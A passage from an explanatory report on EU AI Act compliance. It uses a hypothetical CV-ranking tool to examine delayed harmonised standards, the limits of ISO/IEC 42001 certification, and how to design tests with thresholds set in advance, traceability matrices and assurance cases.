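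On any reading, EN 18286 has little bearing on the tool's test results. It helps with the first step of Annex VI, where the provider verifies its quality management system, but hardly at all with the second, where the provider checks the AI system against the Section 2 requirements. It also doesn't help the company with the stadium face-identification system avoid a notified body, because it isn't one of the standards for the Section 2 requirements.

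### The standards still in preparation

The table shows the status of each standard in October 2026, when the European Parliament updated its research note. "Draft" means that CEN and CENELEC had not yet published the standard, and the prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Standard | Articles of the Act | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Cited on 14 October |
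| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12 to 14 | Draft |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | Draft |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | 10 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | Draft |

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to speed up work on the standards. They let a small group of experts who already worked on the drafts finish the six most delayed ones before the working groups saw them again. They also allowed publication straight after a successful enquiry vote, without the separate formal vote. The boards hoped to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

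Skipping the formal vote gives national bodies less power to stop late changes they dislike. Experts often rewrite a draft considerably in response to comments from the enquiry, and the formal vote is the national bodies' chance to reject the result. A small drafting group can also settle an argument faster simply because fewer people are there to object.

For the CV-ranking company, the date of citation matters more than the date of publication. The Commission took 94 days to give EN 18286 legal effect after its adoption. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the accuracy standard by about 30 August 2027 for it to be cited when the requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027. The assessment could easily take longer, because accuracy and bias are harder subjects than quality management and the Commission will have several standards to review at once.

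The company can't wait until then to design its tests. It could buy the drafts that have gone out for enquiry and use them as a guide to what experts are likely to agree on. But a draft gives no presumption of conformity, and the final text may differ. The company can follow each standard's progress in the work programme that CEN and CENELEC have to publish, but it should check the Official Journal before claiming a presumption.

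### What the Commission can do if standards fail

A system that follows common specifications, the Commission's own rules under Article 41, gets the same presumption as it would from a harmonised standard. The Commission may adopt them only if two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies must have refused its request for standards, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that do not comply with the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Second, the Commission must not have cited a harmonised standard that covers the requirements, and must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

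CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline in August 2025, so the first condition seems to be met for the late standards. The second is harder to judge, because the Act does not define a reasonable period. As long as drafts are progressing, the Commission can say it expects to cite them.

In February 2026 the European Commission said that it had no plans to write common specifications under Article 41, but would reconsider if it received the finished standards and found them inadequate. It also said that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by the delay. The CV-ranking company could use this guidance to learn how the Commission understands a requirement and to plan tests, but following it would not give a presumption of conformity.

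Common specifications would also be harder for providers to depart from than harmonised standards. A company may choose its own solution instead of following a harmonised standard, but if it departs from a common specification, Article 41 requires it to justify that its solution is at least equivalent. A specification may also not last long, because once the Commission cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping parts. A company that built its evidence around the specification might then have to check all of it against the new standard.

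### The dispute over who writes the standards

The European Commission has practical reasons to prefer standards bodies. Their experts know how companies build and test AI systems, and a provider that follows an agreed standard knows what an authority will expect of it. The Commission argues that industry's large role is reasonable because drafting takes technical expertise and companies are the main users of the finished standards.

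Critics object that some of the decisions are not technical. Engineers can say how to calculate the difference between the rates at which a tool recommends men and women for interview, but whether a difference of three percentage points is acceptable is a moral and political question. A standard could set a threshold or leave the choice to the provider. Galvagna (2023) warned in *Inclusive AI governance* that EU policymakers seemed to rely on standards for guidance on fundamental rights, although the bodies writing them appeared to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights.

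The membership of JTC 21 has drawn complaints too. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of the committee and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

The Commission instead cites a 2025 questionnaire by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This may not contradict the campaigners' finding. They counted consultancies with companies, while the questionnaire relied on experts to describe themselves, and a self-employed consultant with corporate clients might well answer "independent". Outsiders cannot easily check, because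 the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission says it has no official statistics.

Civil society has some influence. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU funds part of civil society's participation through grants for standards work of all kinds, which average EUR 1.37 million a year for ANEC, the consumer organisation, and EUR 366,000 for ETUC. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the cost of taking part and the length of the process. Companies that sell AI can more easily send an employee to meetings for several years than charities can.

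Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as a private matter. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed stone used in a Dublin building, the Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone because a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law. It noted that the Commission closely monitors the standards bodies and checks their final drafts. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations sought free access to harmonised standards, and the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

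The first ruling is in tension with what the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025. The Commission denied responsibility for what the standards bodies write and how they work. The group complained to the Ombudsman that July and asked for public minutes and the experts' affiliations. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the result, but maintained that it may not interfere with technical content as long as the standards bodies follow the law and the text matches the Act.

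The Commission also refused to release drafts and minutes. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to these documents, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. By the same reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October 2026, and the Commission has to disclose it on request. The European Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not ruled on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

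The commercial argument for confidentiality is fairly strong for drafts, since few people would pay for a final standard if a nearly identical text were free. It is much weaker for the experts' employers, since publishing names and affiliations would hardly reduce sales. The objection to publishing those comes mainly from the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, which forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent. The Commission also says that applying its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 would exclude people who work for AI providers, but a rule requiring experts to disclose their employer would not have to exclude anybody.

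The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. Anjinho still urged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The decision fairly defends the Commission's conduct, but it does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced or whether its standards will protect applicants from an unfair CV-ranking tool.

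The rules may change, because the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the proposal includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on it, so JTC 21 will probably finish most of the AI Act standards under the present rules.

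## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contributes

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give the CV-ranking company no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited that standard. But Annex VI requires the company to first verify its own quality management system, and if it already holds the certificate, it has probably spent months writing AI policies, training staff and answering an auditor's questions. How much of that work it can reuse for this check depends on what ISO/IEC 42001 required, and the standard leaves many of the important choices to the company.

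### How the standard works

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, and CEN-CENELEC has since published a European edition, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard, so an employer that buys the CV-ranking tool could hold a certificate too.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) reproduces the standard's main clauses. Under these clauses, the company first decides which of its activities the management system covers. It identifies interested parties, such as customers, applicants and regulators, works out what they require, and chooses which of those requirements the system will address. Top management adopts an AI policy, which must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. The company then sets its own AI objectives.

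For the risk assessment, the company writes criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It identifies risks that could help or hinder its objectives, considers their consequences for itself, individuals and society, and estimates how likely each risk is. Repeated assessments must give comparable results.

The company must also carry out an impact assessment of what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies, and take the results into account in its risk assessment. This is the part of ISO/IEC 42001 closest in spirit to the Act, because the company has to consider what the tool could do to a rejected applicant.

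Next the company chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk or keep it at its current level. An example is a rule that two people must approve each new version. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to the online guide *EU AI Act ↔ ISO 42001 mapping*, covering subjects such as testing, event logs, data quality and suppliers. The company compares its choices with this list to check for omissions, and it can add controls of its own. It then writes a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for including or excluding each control. Management approves the plan and accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these measures.

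After that, the company has to keep the management system running. It monitors results, carries out internal audits at planned intervals and corrects the problems it finds. Top management regularly reviews whether the system still works.

Two further standards help with the assessments. ELOT's *ΕΛΟΤ EN ISO/IEC 23894*, the Greek edition of ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI-specific risks and making risk management part of an organisation's AI work. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, covers impact assessments, including when to do one and what to record. Both give guidance, not requirements, so an auditor cannot fail a company for departing from them.

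### From scope to certificate

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) explains that ISO/IEC 42006 builds on it with extra rules for AI. ISO argues that these are needed because auditors must have specialised knowledge to judge how an organisation handles ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. The contents list of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest and how to calculate audit time.

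ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025, about 19 months after the standard it supports. If the CV-ranking company got its certificate in 2024, the auditor worked without these rules, and the company should find out whether the certification body has applied them since. Europe is now adopting ISO/IEC 42006, and the public enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) ended on 10 October 2026.

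The company and the certification body first agree on the scope of the audit, which later appears on the certificate. The certification body then decides how many days the audit needs and chooses auditors. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents, including the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the results of internal audits, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether staff do what the documents describe.

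If the auditors find a serious failure, the company must correct it before it can get the certificate, while a minor one requires only an acceptable plan for correcting it. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal.

Auditors work from samples. If the company has four AI products and released 30 new versions last year, the auditors might examine the records of three releases, interview two engineers and follow one complaint from the first email to the correction. They could finish without opening any test reports on the CV-ranking tool if all three releases belong to other products.

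They also do not run the tool, recalculate the 92% or check whether the recruiters labelled the applications sensibly. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, they consider whether the management system can ensure that the company meets its legal obligations, but according to a note in the standard, this is not a legal compliance audit. The standard also bars companies from using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product conforms, so the CV-ranking company can mention its certificate on its corporate website but cannot put the mark on the tool's login screen.

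Certification of an AI management system is a different procedure from the conformity assessment in Article 43 of the Act, and it has a different subject. The two are easy to confuse because ISO/IEC (2025) define this certification as a "third-party conformity assessment activity". Being allowed to certify management systems does not make a body a notified body.

### Where test results enter the audit

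Auditors see test results mainly when they check the Annex A control on verification and validation. A company that includes this control must document how it tests its AI systems and the criteria it applies.

Suppose the CV-ranking company's procedure requires a new version to reach at least 90% agreement with the recruiters' panel before release. An auditor picks a version and asks for its test report. The report shows 92% agreement, the responsible manager signed it before the release date, and customers received the version the engineers tested, so the company has followed its procedure. If the report had shown 88% and the company had released the version anyway, the auditor would have recorded a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement.

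The company may also use an error rate to estimate the likelihood of a risk, or present several months of results to top management. An auditor who sees the error rate rising could ask what management did about it. But the auditor is checking how the company uses the number. The audit doesn't cover whether 90% is high enough for a tool that affects people's chances of getting a job, unless the company's own criteria address it.

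### Comparison with Article 17 and EN 18286

Article 17 requires a provider to document its quality management system in policies, procedures and instructions, and lists 13 points that the system must cover. EN 18286, which the Commission cited in October 2026, turns those points into more detailed requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out for public enquiry, has an annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. Most have a counterpart, but the annex lists none for clause 4.4, on the strategy for regulatory compliance, or for any of clause 9, on what happens once a system is in use.

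This annex is a rough guide because it matches clauses by heading. It pairs the draft's clause 8, on designing, testing and documenting a product, with clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001, which has only four short parts, on operational planning, risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 covers design and testing in its Annex A. The mapping also understates the overlap in clause 9, where the draft's text on documenting corrective action is, according to a note in the draft, identical to the text in ISO/IEC 42001.

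The table therefore takes the Annex A controls into account. The clause numbers come from the enquiry draft, and some clauses have different numbers in the published standard.

| Subject and point of Article 17(1) | Draft EN 18286 | What ISO/IEC 42001 supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory strategy, (a) | 4.4 | A general commitment to meet applicable requirements | Missing |
| Changes to a system, (a) | 9.3 | General control of changes, with no check for a substantial modification | Partly carried over |
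| Design control, (b) | 8.3 | Optional controls on requirements and design records | Partly carried over |
| Verification and validation, (c) and (d) | 8.4 | An optional control, with criteria that the company sets | Partly carried over |
| Data management, (f) | 8.5 | Optional controls on the source, quality and preparation of data | Partly carried over |
| Post-market monitoring, (h) | 9.4 | Monitoring of performance, without the plan that the Act requires | Partly carried over |
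| Serious incident reporting, (i) | 9.5 | An optional control on informing users | Missing |
| Record-keeping, (k) | 4.5 | Document control in clause 7.5 | Carried over |
| Technical documentation, (k) | 8.7 | An optional control, without the contents that Annex IV requires | Partly carried over |
| Suppliers, (l) | 9.2 | An optional control on suppliers | Partly carried over |
| Accountability, (m) | 5.3 | Roles and responsibilities in clause 5.3 | Carried over |

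Without this strategy, a certified company may have an excellent test report but no document that connects it to Article 15. Under clause 4.4 of the draft, the company must choose whether to meet each requirement in Section 2 of the Act through a harmonised standard, common specifications, another standard or its own solution. If it measures accuracy with a method from an uncited ISO/IEC standard, it must justify the method in the technical documentation and supply objective evidence that the tool meets the requirement.

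Incident reporting is easier to add, but leaving it out could have serious consequences. If the tool ranked applicants lower because of their ethnic origin, this could count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The draft requires companies to report most serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days if somebody has died and two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure. A company that promptly emails its customers about an incident could satisfy the ISO/IEC 42001 control and still miss the legal deadline.

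In most of the "partly carried over" rows, the weakness is that the company may leave the control out if it gives a reason. According to Smith, a harmonised standard for the Act may not let providers select from a list in this way. The draft also requires more of the tests. Test plans must suit the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, include numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for accepting results, and describe the test conditions well enough for somebody to reproduce them. The draft does not set the limits, so the CV-ranking company would have to justify its 90% under either standard.

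### An organisation's objectives and a system's compliance

Even if the company wrote all the missing procedures, the two standards would still cover different subjects. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit concerns how an organisation governs AI. EN 18286 concerns the regulatory conformity of a defined set of AI systems, according to *EN 18286*, a webinar for the certification body BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026). The provider keeps one set of quality management documents but needs separate evidence for each of those systems.

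The two standards also differ in purpose. The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 a company sets its own objectives. The CV-ranking company might aim to halve the time recruiters spend reading applications while keeping agreement above 90%, and it could meet that objective without making applicants any better off.

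The difference is smaller than the definitions suggest, though, because a note in ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation use an understanding of risk that suits its field. One option is the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers how to write about safety in standards. Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as the Act does. A company could therefore build its AI management system around harm to applicants, with an objective for each legal requirement. An auditor could certify that company, but could also certify a competitor that concentrated on its own commercial risks.

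EN 18286 does not settle every question about fundamental rights either. In an example about recruitment software, the draft says it is "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives" about which effects to investigate. But the example illustrates a recommendation rather than a requirement, so the CV-ranking company could conform to the standard without consulting any workers.

EN 18286 does not replace evidence about the system either. The draft's Annex ZA covers the duty to have a risk management system only if the provider uses one that complies with Article 9. The annex does list one requirement from Section 2, the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up technical documentation before the sale. If the published version keeps that entry, the standard could give a presumption of conformity for that sentence even on the literal reading of Article 40. The presumption would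 cover the existence of the documentation, but the company would still have to prove that the tool works.

### How a certified company can sell a non-compliant tool

Suppose the CV-ranking company obtained its certificate in September 2026. It excluded the control on event logs because it had judged them unnecessary in its risk assessment and no law yet required them. Both are valid reasons for leaving out a control under ISO/IEC 42001, so the auditor did not object. The certificate is valid until September 2029, but Article 12 applies when the company sells the tool in early 2028, and a tool that cannot record events automatically does not comply.

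The auditor might catch this in the 2027 surveillance audit, since the company is supposed to track legal requirements that affect its management system, but that would depend on what the auditor chose to look at. The draft of EN 18286 is stricter, because it would have required the company to list record-keeping among the essential requirements and document how it met them.

The company could also fail with every control in place. Its test procedure might feed clean text to the model, as in the example where the file reader garbles two-column CVs. The engineers could follow that procedure and the auditor could confirm that they did, but the employer's applicants would still get the wrong scores.

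Or the company might find that the tool ranks older applicants slightly too low, rate the consequences as moderate, and have the designated manager accept the risk. An auditor would check the assessment against the company's criteria and look for the manager's approval. An authority applying the Act could decide that the company should have reduced the risk further, even if the risk met those criteria.

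The certificate's scope also matters. If the company bought the tool from a start-up last year and its certificate covers only its older payroll software, its website can truthfully say "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", but the certification doesn't apply to the tool. An employer comparing suppliers should ask for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability. All of these examples can happen even if the auditor made no mistake and the company didn't lie.

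### What the company can reuse

Certification still saves the company a good deal of work. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS concludes from the draft's correspondence annexes that most organisations can adapt their existing systems rather than rebuild them. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as high for scope, document control, management responsibility, planning, support, and evaluation and improvement. They find it weakest for controls on the product.

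BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in telling customers that one standard leads easily to the next. But the draft supports much of this assessment. Its notes describe the clauses on leadership, policy and objectives as modified versions of those in ISO/IEC 42001. The CV-ranking company can probably keep its training records, version control for documents, and procedure for investigating failures, although it will have to rewrite its objectives around the Act. Its impact assessment is a sensible starting point for the risk management file under Article 9, because it already describes how the tool could affect applicants.

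ISO/IEC 42001 requires more than the enquiry draft of EN 18286 on internal audits. It has a clause requiring an internal audit programme, while the draft requires reviews of the quality management system and mentions internal audits only as something those reviews should take into account. A company that has audited itself for several years should more easily notice when engineers stop following the test procedure.

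The outside auditor matters more for this company than for one that uses a notified body, because annual surveillance audits partly make up for the lack of outside checks under Annex VI. The audits can also lend modest support to a test result. Article 9 requires the company to set its metrics and thresholds before testing, and an auditor's report that the 90% threshold was already in the procedure in 2026 is good evidence that the company did not choose it after seeing the 92% result.

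None of this makes certification compulsory. The CV-ranking tool and most other Annex III systems don't need a third-party conformity assessment, although the BSI slides state that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need one. A provider can also follow EN 18286 without getting certified, because the presumption of conformity comes from meeting the standard.

A small company with one product, no certificate and a first sale planned for early 2028 would probably spend its money better by starting directly with EN 18286. SGS, another certification body, describes that standard in *EN 18286* (2026) as emphasising technical documentation, testing, validation and post-market monitoring, which the company needs for its declaration anyway. ISO/IEC 42001 makes more sense if customers ask for it, the company sells outside the EU, or it also uses a lot of AI that the Act barely regulates.

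A company that already has the certificate should check each high-risk system against clauses 4.4, 8 and 9 of EN 18286 and write down what is missing. It should also keep the full audit reports. An authority that questions the CV-ranking tool in 2028 will learn little from the certificate, but the reports may show which releases the auditors examined and what they found.

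## Turning a legal requirement into tests

An auditor can confirm that the CV-ranking company followed its test procedure, but the company still has to work out which tests would show that the tool meets the Act. The Act's articles give little guidance on this, and software companies have the same problem with other laws. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites Kosenkov and colleagues' review of research on regulatory compliance, in which 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge reported the abstractness of regulations as one.

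### From an article to a test plan

The company starts by splitting each article into separate duties. Article 15 contains several. The tool must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, it must perform consistently throughout its life, and its instructions must state its accuracy. Under Article 15(4), it must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The 92% agreement with the recruiters' panel helps show that the tool is accurate, but it is almost no evidence that the tool meets the other duties.

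Many legal duties do not call for a test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests, which measure how a system behaves, from controls, which are processes, records and safeguards. It divides the Act into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and lists 66 ways to check them. Only 13 of the 66 are tests, and all seven checks on human oversight are controls.

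For each duty that needs a test, the company writes a claim about how the tool behaves when used for its intended purpose. The claim has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "The tool is robust" is too vague, but "The layout of a CV does not change whether the tool recommends an interview" would be false if two CVs that differed only in layout got different recommendations.

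The company then makes four choices:

- The property is what the claim is about, in this case insensitivity to layout.
- The metric is the number that represents the property. The company uses the share of applications that get a different label when the same CV has two columns instead of one.
- The population is the set of cases that the claim covers, which here means applications for office jobs in every country where the company sells the tool.
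- The threshold is the worst result that the company will accept. It chooses 2%.

The test plan states which version and parts of the system the engineers will test, where the applications come from, and how to count a file that does not open. It also sets the number of cases. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. Those numbers may be enough to find common faults in a chatbot, but they are far too small to check a 2% limit, since 2% of 50 CVs is one CV.

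After the test, the company records what the result does not prove. Engineers tend to skip this step, although they usually know the gaps better than anyone who reads the report later.

### Setting the threshold before the test

Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires providers to test their systems before sale and, as appropriate, at any time during development. They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 9* page reproduces the current text of the article, which the 2026 amendment did not change.

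The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term most naturally means a limit on how often something may happen, such as a changed label in at most 2% of cases. The Act gives no numbers and does not specify how far in advance the provider must set the threshold or who has to approve it.

Suppose the company ran the layout test without first setting a threshold and found that 3.1% of applications changed label. It could then decide that 4% was acceptable and report a pass. If the result had been 5%, it could have chosen 6%. The tool could never have failed, so passing is no evidence that 3.1% is good enough. The measurement would still be correct, and an authority could compare it with its own limit. Choosing the metric afterwards causes the same problem, because an engineer who calculates ten measures of robustness can report only the one with the best result.

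A threshold can be wrong even if it is set before testing. If the CV-ranking company had written 10% into its plan, the tool would have passed easily, but 10% is hard to defend for a tool that affects people's chances of getting a job. IMDA suggests justifying a threshold by comparison with human performance, similar products or the previous version. The company could show recruiters the same CVs in both layouts and, if they change their minds in 2% of cases, use that result to justify a 2% threshold.

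For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends "hard gates", where even rare failures are unacceptable. Its example is Litmus, which tests chatbots for Singapore's government agencies. Litmus has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, but a single failure on something like harmful specialised advice requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

IMDA wants companies to set thresholds before testing to prevent "moving goalposts", but lets them refine the thresholds afterwards if they can justify the change. This is reasonable in engineering terms, because one purpose of testing under Article 9(6) is to find suitable risk management measures, so a company will learn from early tests what is realistic. But if it adjusts a threshold after seeing a result, it should test again on applications that the engineers have not yet used, and keep the old threshold, the failed result and the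 reason for the change.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons" as part of the technical documentation. If the company also dates and signs the threshold, an authority can check whether the threshold came before the test results.

### One duty in a matrix and an assurance case

A traceability matrix is a table that links each duty to the claims, tests and evidence that support it. An assessor can start from a duty and find the test report behind it. The company can also use the table to find duties with no evidence, or tests that no longer support any duty. This is the entry for the layout test, with invented dates and results:

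| Field | Entry for the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Duty | Article 15(4), resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Claim | The layout of a CV does not change whether the tool recommends an interview |
| Metric | Share of applications that get a different label in two columns |
| Population | Applications for office jobs in all countries of sale |
| Threshold | At most 2%, signed on 8 February 2027 |
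| Test | 1,000 applications in both layouts, uploaded to the complete tool |
| First result | 3.1% on 12 April 2027, a failure that led to a new file reader |
| Second result | 1.2% on 14 June 2027, with 1,000 new applications |
| Left unproved | Scanned CVs, other layouts, and changes in rank that do not cross the cut-off |

The last row matters because the tool ranks people. A two-column CV could move an applicant from 3rd place to 19th without changing the label "interview", so the metric would not count the drop. The 1.2% comes from a sample, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

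The matrix records that evidence exists, but not why 1.2% should be enough to show that the tool is as resilient as possible. To explain that, the company needs an assurance case, a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim and states its assumptions. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 describes how to structure one.

The company's main claim might be that the tool treats applicants alike however they format their CVs, as far as the company can reasonably achieve. It supports this with four smaller claims:

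- The company knows which formats applicants use. The evidence is a count of formats in 5,000 uploaded files.
- The tool gives the same label whichever format it receives. The evidence is the layout test.
- If the tool cannot read a file, it alerts the recruiter and does not give the applicant a low score. The evidence is a test with 200 damaged files.
- No practical change would reduce the remaining errors much further. The evidence is a record of the alternatives that engineers tried.

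Writing the argument down makes its weak points easier to see. If the count shows that 8% of applicants upload scans, the layout test has left out a sizeable group. The threshold came from a comparison with recruiters, but Article 15(4) requires more than matching them. If a better file reader is cheap, 1.2% may not be good enough even though the tool passed. The argument also assumes that employers upload the original files, so it fails for an employer who first pastes every CV into a spreadsheet.

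A company that writes its own assurance case will tend to look for evidence in its favour. It should therefore give the argument and any customer complaints about unread CVs to somebody who did not build the tool, and ask them to find reasons the main claim might be false.

A matrix or an assurance case can help the company show compliance in its technical documentation, though the Act requires neither. The amended Article 11 lets small and medium-sized companies provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must create. The form may shorten the paperwork, but the company still has to show that the tool meets every requirement.

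### Published mappings

Researchers and public bodies have published mappings that a company can use as a starting point. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates the Act into benchmarks for large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. The framework derives technical requirements from six ethical principles in recital 27 of the Act and matches them with existing benchmarks where possible. For robustness, one check is whether a model does worse on multiple-choice questions that contain spelling errors or unfamiliar dialects.

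COMPL-AI ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models and converted every result to a score between 0 and 1. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 for two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B, to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo. The range was much wider for technical robustness and safety, from 0.40 to 0.83. No model scored above 0.68 on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

Those models are now far out of date, but the list of properties the researchers could not measure is still useful. They found no adequate tool for explaining a language model's outputs, and no clear technical definition of corrigibility, meaning how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. They produced no benchmark for human oversight because they treated it as a matter for the whole system and society. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data, but only because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in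 any of them.

COMPL-AI's overall score is a poor guide to compliance. Guldimann and colleagues used a simple average because the Act does not rank its requirements. But a provider has to meet all of them, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. Mistral-7B scored 0.72 overall despite scoring 0.40 on robustness, largely because it scored 0.99 on privacy and data governance and 0.98 on societal and environmental well-being. The researchers state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software. They hoped it would inform the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which covers different duties.

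The later mapping by Buscemi and colleagues is closer to what the CV-ranking company needs. It covers all kinds of AI system, includes controls as well as tests, and marks whether each check concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. They applied it to software at the vehicle manufacturer Scania that looks for cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. For example, they turned a general check on human oversight into a specific check on whether engineers can override the software's decisions. The case shows that engineers can use the mapping on a real system, but not that an authority would accept the results, particularly as the AI Act hardly applies directly to vehicles.

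Assessors in Germany have had an assessment catalogue since 2021, before the Act existed. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a translation of it. According to the *AI Assessment Catalog* page of Fraunhofer IAIS, the research institute that led the work, the catalogue lists established indicators for measuring a target where possible and explains how to document technical and organisational measures over an application's life.

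This catalogue is one of three main sources for the test criteria in the MISSION KI quality standard, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. VDE's November 2025 press release, *Verifiable AI quality*, lists Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC Germany and TÜV AI.Lab among the partners that developed the standard. A company using the standard describes the use case, analyses the damage a malfunction could cause, and then assesses quality. It must always examine reliability, but it can leave out other values if the analysis shows they do not apply. The standard is voluntary and meant for low-risk AI. The CV-ranking company could use the method, but it could not leave out a requirement of the Act in the same way.

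Singapore's AI Verify is broader. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page, it launched in May 2022 and was extended to generative AI in May 2025. The current version has 106 checks under 11 principles, and only one of them concerns explainability. Each check links a desired outcome to a process and the evidence for it. For example, a company that wants to inform consumers about its AI writes a communication policy, and the policy document is the evidence. Separate software runs technical tests, and IMDA's Starter Kit gives more detail on how to design them.

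AI Verify also has crosswalks, which match parts of one framework with parts of another. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, they are meant to show how a company that adopts one framework can meet the criteria of the other. One crosswalk covers ISO/IEC 42001. Another covers guidance on generative AI from NIST, the US standards institute, which published the crosswalk in May 2025 (NIST, 2025).

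### How mappings go wrong

A metric can measure a different property from the one in the claim. A test's construct validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and called for better practice in establishing validity. It warned that a high score on a benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading, and that policy based on it may lack good evidence.

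The Act requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output. COMPL-AI, by Guldimann and colleagues, measures this through calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Calibration would help a recruiter decide how far to trust a score, but it would not explain why the tool ranked an applicant low. COMPL-AI acknowledges that calibration misses parts of interpretability.

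Buscemi and colleagues list calibration as the only check under "accuracy and uncertainty", although they cover performance results more generally under technical documentation. A tool that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence would pass a calibration check perfectly but still be inaccurate.

Engineers can also mistakenly test the model alone instead of the whole system. If the layout test had used clean text, it would have skipped the faulty file reader and given a perfect 0%.

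COMPL-AI tests models in isolation because its creators did not assume access to anything else. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report on a pilot in Singapore, argues that testers should shift from models to complete applications, because data sources and other connected systems add points of failure. According to the OECD, Singapore's testing sandbox also focuses on applications, but it does not give regulatory approval.

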